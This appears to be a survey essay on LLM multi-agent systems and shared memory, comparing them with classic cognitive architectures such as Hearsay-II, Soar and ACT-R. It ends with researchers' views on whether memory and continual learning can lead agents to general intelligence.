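The paper reports gains of 13% to 57% over the best alternative. The 57% gain was for Qwen3-Coder, which started from a score of only 5. The blackboard helped most with large collections. On astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.5 with assigned tasks to 18.0 with the blackboard. This fits Salemi and colleagues' explanation that a main agent can't have full information about every group of files, so it often assigns the task to the wrong helper. But the blackboard also cost 1.8 times as much per question as assigned tasks, and some of the gain may come from the extra work done.

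Unlike Hearsay-II, this system has the helpers write their replies on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they don't influence one another. A mistake by one helper can't mislead the rest, but a helper can't build on another's partial result the way Hearsay-II's programs did with "any".

### Kosmos

The agents in Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, do build on one another's results. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, with some agents writing code to analyse the data and others searching the scientific literature. It adds summaries of their results to a structured record, the "world model", and uses it to choose the next tasks. An average run involves about 200 agent runs, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

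In one run, Kosmos investigated why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are vulnerable in ageing mice. Data analysis showed that the gene Atp10a was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones. A literature search identified its product as a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age and that nine related genes declined with it, so they weren't compensating for the loss. Kosmos proposed that the fats then reach the cell's surface, where they signal immune cells to consume the neuron. The researchers found the same pattern in an independent dataset. Each step in the run depended on a result that another agent had added to the shared record.

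Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing those links, and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted results (about 19 statements, judging by the percentages). Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

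Collaborating scientists estimated that a 20-cycle run of Kosmos did work that would have taken them about six months. They also counted a larger number of valuable findings after 20 cycles than after five or ten, which suggests that the shared record kept the work coherent as it grew. A direct test would compare Kosmos with the same agents working without the record.

### Coding agents in one repository

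For coding agents, the usual shared store is the project's repository, which contains its files and a history of every change. Each agent can work on its own copy, or branch, and merge its changes when they are ready. The code records the current state of the solution, like the entries on a blackboard. An agent can work on a function that another wrote earlier without the two exchanging messages. Automated tests check the code without relying on any agent's opinion.

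*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that larger teams of agents used more tokens in total to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. The title refers to a 1975 book in which Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because they have to spend more time communicating. Token counts don't measure speed or quality, so a larger team could still be worth using if it finished sooner or produced a better application.

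### When a team does better than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of teams with single agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In "centralised" teams, one agent assigned the work and combined the results. "Decentralised" teams discussed the problem in rounds, and "hybrid" teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

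| Task | One agent's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

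The changes are relative to one agent's score. Across all tasks and team structures, the average was −0.3%.

The two extremes may differ because financial analysis can be divided among agents and crafting can't. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. To craft a diorite wall, an agent has to look up the recipe, put six blocks in the grid and craft, in that order. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about a task that one agent could do alone.

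Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the numerator was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Single agents scored well below 45% on command-line tasks, yet teams gained almost nothing there. The general tendency has better support than the threshold, and it suggests that teams will lose some of their advantage as single agents improve. The strongest models in the study were from the GPT-5 generation, which is now more than a year old.

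The agents in these teams communicated by messages and had no blackboard. The paper excludes blackboards on the grounds that the classical ones needed structured entries instead of ordinary language. A shared record could reduce the need for each agent to compress what it knows into messages, a problem that Kim and colleagues identify, but it would not make a sequence of dependent steps any easier to divide among agents.

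### How a shared store goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. System design faults, such as agents repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history, accounted for 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% were breakdowns between agents, and 23.5% were failures to check results properly. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the proportions may be different today.

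Some of these failures depend on shared memory. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with private memories that work for different people or organisations. These agents did not repeat steps, lose history or unexpectedly restart conversations, because each kept its own context. Other failures were more severe.

A shared store can fail in ways that a message channel can't. Suppose three agents work on the billing software with the failing date test and share one notes file. Agent A writes that to_local() returns dates a day early. Agent B repairs the function but doesn't update the note. Agent C reads the outdated note, corrects the function a second time and makes every date a day late. One remedy is to store the version of the code with each note that describes it, so that the harness can warn C that the code has since changed. That works for facts about files,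 but a note such as "the customer prefers short invoices" has no version to compare.

Agents can also overwrite each other's changes. If A and B both read version 7 of the notes, and each adds a line and saves the whole file, whoever saves last erases the other's line. The standard remedy in databases is to accept a change only if the writer started from the latest version. If A saves first, the file moves to version 8, so B's save fails and B has to read the file again. Version-control software similarly stops a merge when two agents have edited the same lines, but it can't detect a conflict in meaning. If A changes to_local() to return Greenwich time while B writes a report in another file that expects New York time, the changes merge without an error, and only a test of the finished report will reveal the problem. Kosmos avoids some collisions by updating its record after the parallel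 tasks have finished. Hearsay-II's programs could add rival hypotheses without deleting the old ones, so the choice between them could wait until more evidence was available.

The hardest failure to catch is a mistake that other agents read as fact. A might write "suspect time zones", B might shorten this to "cause: time zones" in a summary, and C might cite both as independent support. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an unchecked error can travel along a whole chain of agents, and that checking each agent separately can't replace checking the system's overall result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a forecasting example in which the later agents in a sequence produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

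A coordinator that reviews the work might help, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, but these figures measure extra work visible in the transcripts. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the larger figures did not help predict performance once the analysis included other features of the teams. Links to sources, as in Kosmos, would show that B's and C's claims both go back to A's guess, but not whether a conclusion follows from its sources, which is where Kosmos was weakest.

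Asking the agents to criticise one another can make things worse. In another of the forecasting cases, one agent held a correct minority view, and criticism from the other agents suppressed it. Hearsay-II had a better test because it could compare a proposed word with the recording instead of relying on the other programs' judgments. Coding agents can similarly check their work by running the code. A forecast can't be checked this way until the event happens, so it is safer to keep the minority view in the record with its evidence than to make the agents agree.

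## What earlier cognitive architectures contributed

Hearsay-II's designers built it only to understand speech. Other researchers wanted one design that could support every kind of intelligent behaviour, which they called a cognitive architecture. Its memories and control processes stay the same from task to task, while the knowledge inside them changes. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred such architectures. The oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. CoALA takes much of its vocabulary from Soar.

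### Production systems

Soar and ACT-R use production rules to store knowledge of how to act. Each rule has a condition and an action, and can fire when the condition matches the current situation. The idea comes from mathematical logic, where Emil Post in 1943 described logical systems as sets of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. For example, the rule XYZ → XWZ lets one replace XYZ with XWZ wherever it appears.

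Such rules only list the permitted steps. They become an algorithm when combined with a way to choose which rule to apply next, such as a fixed order of priority. Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with three rules that divide a number by five. In the version below, a row of strokes stands for the number, D is a marker, and the highest matching rule always applies.

1. D///// → /D
2. D → D, then stop
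3. (nothing) → D

If the number is eleven, only rule 3 matches at first, and it puts a D in front of the strokes. Rule 1 then applies twice, each time replacing five strokes after the D with one stroke before it. That leaves //D/, and rule 2 stops the process with the answer 2, remainder 1.

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human problem solving using production rules whose conditions referred to goals and facts about the world. In one of their examples, a thermostat has a rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off. Another rule calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32°. If the temperature is below 32° and the furnace is off, both rules apply. A system with thousands of rules runs into such conflicts all the time, so it needs a general way to resolve them.

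### Soar: from an impasse to a new rule

Soar dates from the early 1980s, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its current form. A Soar agent acts by choosing operators, which are possible steps such as going through a door, adding two numbers or searching memory. Some rules propose operators, and others evaluate them by producing preferences, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". A fixed procedure uses all the preferences to select one operator, which other rules then carry out.

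Sometimes the agent doesn't know enough to continue. It may have no operator to propose, several operators and no way to choose between them, or a chosen operator that no rule can carry out. Soar treats each case as an impasse and opens a subproblem, called a substate, where it runs the same cycle of proposing, evaluating and applying operators. Suppose a delivery robot in a hallway has to reach the kitchen. Its working memory includes a map showing that door A opens onto an office and door B onto the kitchen.

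| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A rule proposes going through any open door. It fires twice, once for each door. |
| Impasse | No rule compares the doors, so the choice is a tie. |
| Subproblem | The robot uses the map to imagine going through each door. Only door B leads to the kitchen. |
| Result | The robot adds a preference for door B to the original problem. This breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the subproblem. |
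| Chunking | Soar saves a new rule: if the goal is a room and a proposed door opens onto that room, prefer that door. |

Chunking is Soar's method for learning rules. It works backwards from a result to find which facts in the original problem the result depended on, and these become the conditions of a new rule. For example, if a robot solves a problem and the colour of the doors didn't affect the result, the rule leaves colour out. The next time those conditions are met, the rule fires immediately and the robot doesn't have to work out the solution again.

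The new rule can carry over errors from the reasoning it replaces, such as a false belief the robot had about how doors work. Soar doesn't chunk decisions that depend on numerical estimates of reward, because the same subproblem might produce a different result another time.

Soar has separate long-term memories for facts and events. It saves a snapshot of the original problem's working memory after every decision, so the agent doesn't have to judge in advance which events will matter. An agent that keeps a notes file has to make that judgement each time it writes.

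### ACT-R: which memory comes back

According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), ACT-R's main purpose is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build capable agents. ACT-R's working memory is a small, fixed set of buffers, so the system often has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. An item's activation affects whether the system retrieves it and how long retrieval takes.

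The basic part of activation depends on when the system has used the item before. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the formula:

B = ln(Σ tₖ⁻ᵈ)

Here tₖ is the time since the k-th use, and d sets how fast the effect of each use fades. Usually d is 0.5, so each use contributes 1/√tₖ. If the system used an item 1, 4 and 100 hours ago, the contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6 and give a B of about 0.47. An item used only once, an hour ago, has a B of 0. An item used 20 times about 100 hours ago has a sum of 2 and a B of about 0.69, the highest of the three.

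The recency score in Generative Agents' simulated village couldn't reflect this distinction, because it depended only on the latest retrieval. The contribution of a single use in ACT-R also decays differently, quickly at first and then slowly. Between 100 and 1,000 hours after that use, it drops to about a third of its value, while the village's score drops to about a ninetieth.

The full formula adds the influence of the current context:

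Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Each element j of the current goal gets an equal share Wⱼ of a fixed amount of attention. The strength of association Sⱼᵢ between j and item i is approximately log(P(i | j) / P(i)), which is high when i comes up more often with j than it does overall. Soar uses a similar method for its memory of facts. In Laird's example, the word "bank" is more likely to bring to mind the side of a river if the person is canoeing.

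Keeping track of every use takes a lot of memory and processing time, as Petrov (2006) notes in *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, though the paper also calls the base-level equation one of the pillars of ACT-R's success. Programmers still use the equation. Pensyve, a current software library, scores stored memories with it, measuring time in seconds. Changing from hours to seconds lowers every B by ln 60, or about 4.1, so the ranking stays the same but any fixed cut-off would have to be lowered by the same amount.

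ACT-R also learns rules, by merging two that fire one after the other. The new rule starts with a low rating, which repetition has to raise, whereas Soar can use a new rule straight away. To make Soar match human learning closely, researchers had to change it so that it also needed repetition.

### What forty years of work achieved

Researchers have used cognitive architectures in robots, military simulations and tutoring software. By 2022, agents built on one architecture, Soar, had controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some had run for 30 days without interruption. Soar could hold millions of items in memory and still run in real time. One Soar agent, Rosie, learned new tasks from an instructor's explanations in simple English.

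Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like intelligence. He gave it eight "yes" ratings, including those for planning and for acting in real time. Five ratings were "partial", including those for using language and for learning from experience. The two "no" ratings were for a sense of self and for common sense. He suggested that the results could be read more harshly, because many of the "yes" ratings show that a capability exists in some Soar agents but not that it is broad enough for every task. After 40 years of work on Soar, he wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

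The largest practical obstacle was how much knowledge people had to write by hand. To approach an object, Laird's example robot needs a rule that proposes moving forward if the goal is to pick the object up, the robot can see it and is lined up with it, nothing is in the way, and it isn't yet close enough. Another rule has to define "close enough" as within 8 inches. Chunking doesn't solve this, because it can only summarise reasoning the agent could already do. Even Rosie depended on a large stock of prepared rules and facts.

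Sumers and colleagues argue that cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI because they needed many rules written in advance and worked only where someone could describe the situation in logical terms. A language model greatly reduces both obstacles because it accepts ordinary text and gains a vast amount of everyday and technical knowledge from training. For example, the agent with the failing invoice test suspected a time zone problem when dates were a day early, though nobody had written a rule linking the two.

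Researchers have also tried to give this knowledge to the older systems. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. Laird, Wray and colleagues explored putting a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, inside Soar as a memory that learns from the agent's experience.

A developer of a language-model agent still has to write instructions, provide tools and decide what counts as success. This is much less work than writing thousands of rules, but errors in rules were easier to locate. If a Soar agent wrongly treated 8 feet as "close enough", a person could find the faulty rule and correct it, whereas a similar error in a language model has no obvious location.

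### Is a language model a production system?

Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model itself resembles a production system. If X is a prompt and Y a continuation, a call to the model works like the production rule X → X Y, which replaces X with X followed by Y. Because the software draws Y at random from many possible continuations, they call the model a probabilistic production system.

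Common prompting methods then become short sequences of rules. Below, Q is a question, E a set of worked examples, O a retrieved text, A an answer and C a critique.

| Method | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plain question | Q → Q A |
| Examples first | Q → E Q → E Q A |
| Retrieval | Q → Q O → Q O A |
| Self-critique | Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A |

Language models need outside control, as production rules do. Post's rules leave open which step comes next, and a language model doesn't determine which prompts it will receive or what happens to its output. Cognitive architectures supplied that control for production rules, so they are a sensible place to look for ways to control a language model.

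Other properties of production systems don't carry over to language models. Sumers and colleagues point out that production rules are readable, unlike a model's weights, and that random sampling makes the model harder to analyse and control. A production rule also checks only a few facts, while a model's output can depend on the whole prompt, which is why swapping in synonyms could disrupt ReAct.

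For agents, the most important difference between production rules and language models is that rules can fail to match. Soar opens a subproblem when this happens. A language model produces some continuation for any prompt, even when it has no relevant information, so the harness needs another sign of trouble, such as a failed test. Soar also adds rules during a task, through a process called chunking, whereas calling a language model doesn't change its weights.

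The analogy is also very broad. Even a search engine or a pocket calculator fits the pattern X → X Y if you append its output to its input. The analogy gives a reason to try the old control methods on language models, but only experiments can show whether they help. Sumers and colleagues imagine a future model that could simulate memory and decision-making in its own context, or even in its weights, which would leave less for an architecture to do.

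### Recurring patterns and the gaps they predict

Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, compared the two traditions in more detail. They looked for solutions that recur in architectures of different origins, because they thought these were likely to matter for general intelligence. Examples include separate memories for facts and events, splitting a task into smaller ones, and a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They found at least partial versions of many of these patterns in language-model agents.

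Wray and colleagues compared ReAct with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which consider several options, commit to one and keep to it until they have a reason to reconsider. ReAct has no separate commitment step. The researchers asked whether adding one would improve its results, but didn't test this.

They also compared the village's memory stream with human episodic memory. People tend to remember an event when they return to a similar setting, such as a childhood home. The village's software stored some of the objects in a scene but little of the wider setting, and it retrieved memories by similarity of meaning. The characters also couldn't deliberately search their memories.

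From these comparisons, Wray and colleagues identified two gaps in the agents of early 2025:

- **Reconsideration.** An agent needs a way to decide when to give up a goal or plan. Language models tend to continue in the direction they have started, so an agent that suspects time zones might go on looking for time-zone errors after the evidence has ruled them out.
- **Knowledge compilation.** An agent should save the result of costly reasoning in a form that it can reuse cheaply, as Soar does by chunking. Voyager did this with programs. Reflexion's critiques helped with repeated attempts at one task but hardly at all with new tasks.

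They predicted that filling the second gap would bring back the utility problem. Every saved result makes the memory larger and slower to search, so finding saved results can take an agent more time than reusing them saves. Builders of cognitive architectures had to account for this when designing their learning methods.

Wray and colleagues also found a pattern that seems to be new, in which a model checks each of its outputs without outside feedback. In one version, the model produces several answers and picks the most common. The older architectures had less use for this because their rules didn't give a different answer each time. The check can be as unreliable as the answer, and if each check also has to be checked, the process could continue indefinitely.

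### What researchers have rebuilt

By July 2026, some of these gaps had narrowed. That month, Fan and Lan compared ten cognitive architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. They gave each match two codes, one of which describes the relationship: documented borrowing (E1), similar working structure (E2), a different solution to the same problem (E3), or similar structure without evidence of borrowing (E4).

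The other code measures how much of the mechanism an architecture has. At D0 there is only a similar idea, at D1 a function that software can call, and at D2 an explicit record of the relevant state. At D3 a trigger makes the mechanism act on its own, and at D4 experience changes how it acts later. The table gives the highest level Fan and Lan found for each architecture.

| Architecture and its main mechanism | What newer systems do | Level | What is missing |
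|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R: activation and rule ratings | Learn what to store, retrieve and discard | D4 | A link between activation, retrieval time and the value of actions |
| Soar: impasse, subproblem, new rule | Diagnose errors, branch off from an earlier state, learn from failures | D3–D4 | All of these in one process |
| CLARION: explicit rules and practised skills that improve each other | Correct written conditions and learned behaviour against each other | D4 | A reliable way to tell when a skill applies |
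| LIDA: competition and broadcast | Broadcast selected content; learn which agents to include | D3–D4 | Learning which content to broadcast |
| Hearsay-II: blackboard and scheduler | Share messages and state | D2 | A scheduler that values partial solutions |
| BDI: lasting commitments | Track beliefs, goals and plans explicitly | D3 | General rules for continuing, suspending or dropping a goal |
| MIDCA: a second process that monitors reasoning | Redesign the agent between trials | D4 | Changing the method during a task |
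| ICARUS: skills tied to recognised situations | Choose, check and repair skills | D4 | No major part |
| EPIC: processors with time limits and bottlenecks | Adjust work to the available budget | D3 | Interrupting one kind of work for another |
| Sigma: uncertainty carried through every decision | Use uncertainty to ask for help or stop | D3 | One estimate of uncertainty shared by all stages |

Little of this is documented as borrowing from earlier architectures. The only systems in the table with an E1 code are agents that explicitly use BDI. Most of the others reached similar solutions to similar problems, so the older architectures may be more useful as a collection of tested designs than as an explanation of where current agents came from.

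The individual parts are now common, and Fan and Lan see the main gaps in how the parts work together. They identify five missing combinations:

- memory activation with retrieval time and the value of the resulting action
- a specific type of impasse with a protected subproblem and a reusable solution
- competition for a limited workspace with learning about what to let in
- a lasting commitment with rules for reconsidering it and the power to change methods
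- uncertainty with decisions about resources, interruptions and when to stop

Reflexion shows why the second combination could matter. Its critique giving the lamp's location was useful only in the same room, but the agent stored it without that condition. Chunking would have created a rule whose conditions included every fact the solution relied on.

Fan and Lan listed a sixth combination but removed it when they found that a system called GraSP already had all its parts. GraSP estimates which skills suit a task, checks each step, tries limited repairs, and makes a new plan if those fail.

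A single coder assigned all the levels. Fan and Lan call them provisional, report no measure of agreement between coders, and acknowledge that different codes could lead to a different list of gaps. Their sample also leaves out the 2025 blackboard system in which helpers volunteer for posted requests, so Hearsay-II's low level may partly reflect that omission. They have no evidence yet that filling the five gaps would make agents better.

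AI systems could instead find good designs by trial and error. ADAS and AFlow, two of the systems in the review, already use test results to search for better agents or workflows. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) objects that this could sacrifice interpretability and ignore decades of knowledge about which methods suit which problems. Those are good reasons to include the old designs in the search, but if a new design did better on fair tests, it would be the better choice for performance.

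### The same name for different mechanisms

Comparisons like these can mislead when architectures use the same term for different mechanisms, as even Soar and ACT-R do. A "chunk" is a learned rule in Soar but a unit of stored information in ACT-R. "Working memory" is an open-ended network of facts in Soar but a few buffers in ACT-R. Laird found the two architectures very similar overall, yet there is no straightforward way to convert a program from one to the other.

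The word "memory" has an even wider range of meanings in language-model agents than in earlier cognitive architectures. It can refer to a saved state, a log of events, a searchable store or a library of programs. In Soar and ACT-R, an agent can't read or directly change the activation of its own memories, and can only influence it indirectly, for example by using an item again. By contrast, "Generative Agents" simulated a village of characters and used a language model to score the importance of their memories, so the model's errors could directly affect what a character remembered.

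Fan and Lan therefore ask what a mechanism reads, what triggers it, what it controls and how it changes with experience. They give four tests for common features of agent software:

| Feature | Older mechanism it resembles | What it must also have to count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Message channel | LIDA's global workspace | Competition for limited space, and a broadcast of the winner |
| Saved checkpoint | Soar's subproblem | A specific type of impasse that opens a separate subproblem |
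| Handing a task to another agent | BDI's intention | A lasting commitment, and a rule for reconsidering it |
| Guardrail that blocks an action | MIDCA's monitoring | A diagnosis, and the power to change the method in use |

A coding harness that restores an earlier version of the files after a failed test has a checkpoint. It would come closer to Soar if it also identified the kind of failure, worked on a solution separately from the main task, and saved that solution along with the conditions under which it applies.

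These tests measure similarity to the older designs, and a system can fail them and still work well. Restoring the files and trying again may be enough for many programming tasks. Fan and Lan propose adding each missing combination to an existing agent, keeping the model, tools and budget the same, and checking whether the addition improves the results enough to be worth including.

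## Three views on whether this leads to general intelligence

Filling the gaps that Fan and Lan identified might make agents more useful, but researchers would still disagree about whether an agent built around a language model can become generally intelligent. Some think it can, given a good memory and the means to direct its own work. Others think no store of notes can make up for a model that doesn't itself learn. A third group would make the language model one part of a larger system controlled by something else.

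### Adding what the model lacks

Seth Herd spent about 23 years modelling how the brain produces complex thought, and he now works on AI safety. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he compares today's agents to an office worker who knows a great deal but can't form new memories. The worker could do simple tasks by following written instructions. But even data entry has recurring errors and odd cases. An ordinary employee learns these quickly after a hint that two fields tend to get swapped, while the forgetful worker's supervisor has to put every such hint into the instructions, much as developers of agents do now. Memory would also save money and prevent some mistakes, because an agent wouldn't have to repeat difficult reasoning and risk getting it wrong the second time.

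Herd thinks language models also lack executive function, psychologists' term for the ways people direct their own thinking, such as setting goals, noticing mistakes and changing course. In an ordinary chat, the user does most of this by setting the goal, judging the reply and deciding what to ask next. Herd argues that adding memory and executive function could give a language model all the cognitive capacities of a human.

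He expects the additions to strengthen one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. Searching its memory for "hairbrush" may turn up little of use, but the search can be much more specific if a separate model call first works out which step failed. If the problem was at the checkout, the agent needs its records of ordering from similar websites. If it couldn't find the product, it needs records of shops that listed hairbrushes under another name. Memory also helps planning, because the agent can plan in broad steps, store the details of each one and retrieve them when needed. On this view, an experiment that adds only a memory or only a planner will underestimate what the two can do together.

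A mistake in one part can also spread to the others. If the agent wrongly blames the checkout, it retrieves the wrong memories and may then save a false lesson.

Herd's argument assumes that language models already have good enough fast, automatic judgement, that the missing abilities can be added from outside, and that the parts can work together through ordinary text and simple software commands. The third assumption is the least certain, because brain systems exchange far richer signals than sentences. Herd wrote in 2023 that the details of these connections in the brain were complex but that language would probably carry enough information.

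In 2025 he thought the main obstacle was that agents weren't competent enough to decide for themselves what to store and recall, so developers made those choices. He counts further training of the weights as memory, along with notes and retrieval, so he isn't committed to a model that never changes. In his overview of his work, as it stood in September 2026, he still wrote that people can probably develop agents of this kind to about human levels of competence and autonomy. He has also said he could be wrong about the route, because model calls might cost too much or the separate difficulties might add up until plain larger models overtake it.

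### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) makes the narrower claim that good notes can provide most of the practical benefits of continual learning. Training a model on its own day's work usually fails because there is too little data and new training tends to overwrite old abilities (catastrophic forgetting). The post proposes that the model instead write two kinds of text after each task. Short memories, such as "this company prefers German", go into every later prompt, while longer documentation stays on disk until the model needs it.

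In the post's example, an agent has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for a task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. If the agent does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each, it will fill that space in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories, compresses them and carries on. These figures are made up, and the post describes them as close to a worst case. If the agent saved only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

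Under this plan, the notes hold what the agent has learned about a particular job, and each new model improves the agent's general ability. The author thinks the same division exists in people, who keep gaining knowledge as adults but don't get better at abstract reasoning. People need to change their brains to remember things partly because they can hold only about ten items in mind at once. A model can take in a whole file of notes at once, so it may have less need to change its weights.

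Writing such notes is hard because the model has to distinguish what it learned during the task, which a fresh copy will lack, from what was already in its weights. The author suggests training for this directly, but hasn't tried it. One copy of the model would finish a task and write notes, and another would use them to attempt a new task. The reward would depend on both results, minus a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the new tasks would be similar to the first, 1% would be exact repeats, and 10% would be unrelated so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

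A reader objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its prompt but can't learn from it to play as well as the best humans, even with as much experience as they had. The author answered that a model can already play an invented game after reading the rules, and that if it also recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next copy would play better. The reader replied that much of a strong player's skill can't be usefully written down. Both accept that notes can help and disagree only about how good a player can get by using them.

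The reader's other point, which is harder to answer, is that new models don't train on what a particular customer's agent has seen. Frequent releases therefore improve the model in general without teaching it that customer's trade, and whatever the agent learned there has to stay in notes. The author argues that this would become a problem only if a job kept producing a lot of information that had to stay in the prompt, and did so faster than context windows grew and better models could compress it.

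### The language model as inner speech

The philosopher Cameron Buckner starts from a lower opinion of language models. He argues that a model trained on the writing of a whole society has no single point of view and no lasting goals, emotions or memories of its own. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but deleting the insult from the prompt also removes the anger. He says this description fits GPT-3 better than later systems.

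In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes using a language model to do what inner speech does for people. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks and later do so silently. A rhyme about rabbit ears can help a child tie a shoelace by keeping the steps in order and directing attention to the right loop. Adults seem to depend on inner speech too. When experimenters had adults repeat sentences aloud or silently, the adults became worse at regaining their bearings in tasks that required combining the shape of a space with other cues.

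The philosopher Andy Clark listed six things language does for a thinker. For example, it labels things to make them easier to remember, helps the thinker keep to a plan, and turns a thought into an object the thinker can inspect and revise. Buckner thinks a language model could do the same for other neural networks that handle sight, movement, memory and imagination.

Google's Inner Monologue robot, from 2022, was an early attempt. Separate networks described the scene and reported whether each action had worked, in plain sentences added to the language model's prompt. When asked to put blocks into bowls of a different colour, the model chose a bowl for each block and gave the instructions one at a time. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and included a hint about its weight, and the model proposed finding a lighter one.

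Buckner also cites Tree of Thoughts, a system that had GPT-4 propose several next steps, rate them and explore the promising ones. It solved 74% of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Many newer models do some of this exploring on their own before they reply.

Buckner's proposal supports the first view, but his composite needs more than a harness and a folder of notes. He also wants networks trained for the abilities that language doesn't provide. If those networks worked just as well without any sentences from the language model, his case for inner speech would be much weaker.

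### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over 100 hours trying to use language models for work on the show. They tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped write essays. In June 2025 he rated the results five out of ten, which he found impressive. But he was disappointed that the models didn't get better with practice, as a human assistant would. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, quotes him calling this a "huge huge problem" and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

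Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries, the teacher improves the notes after that attempt fails, and so on. Patel thinks no student would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became, because real students learn by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting.

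He had seen something similar with Claude Code. He and the agent would find a way to make a program faster, and after compaction the agent would undo it because the summary had left out the reason for the change. He expects such losses to be worse outside programming, where less of the work is text. His human editors improved by noticing many small things about the audience and his taste, and nobody had to design a training course for each of these things.

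Patel's comparison is a little unfair to agents because his students are all beginners, whereas a model starts each session highly skilled and needs notes only for what is particular to the job. A note about why a program was changed would have prevented the mistake he describes. His argument is stronger for skills that even experts can't put into words, such as sensing which moment of a two-hour interview will hold a stranger's attention.

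Patel also uses this to explain why large companies have been slow to change how they work. He thinks it is hard to get normal human labour out of the models, and *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him rejecting the idea that the companies' managers are too old-fashioned. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that Patel was describing "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thought a model could already make useful suggestions for his newsletter if it had every post tagged by topic and performance. He expected that by about 2027, better handling of context would produce something that feels like rapid adaptation.

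In December 2025 Patel added that AI companies were paying to train language models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this training would be pointless if the models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. But a company that expects models to learn on the job soon might still reasonably pay for the training, since it can sell the Excel skills in the meantime.

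Patel's test of his view is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning this way in any office job by 2032.

### Learning within a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, makes a more general argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His example of real learning is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Each game changed its weights, and over many games it went from random moves to expert play without any expert to copy. He thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way over a lifetime.

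He argues that no system of scratchpads could replace the 20 years a 15-year-old would spend becoming an expert in some field. He also imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of a century, and says they would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. To test whether language models could do the same, he suggests giving one a textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data, without changing its weights. He is confident that it couldn't understand, criticise and extend the field.

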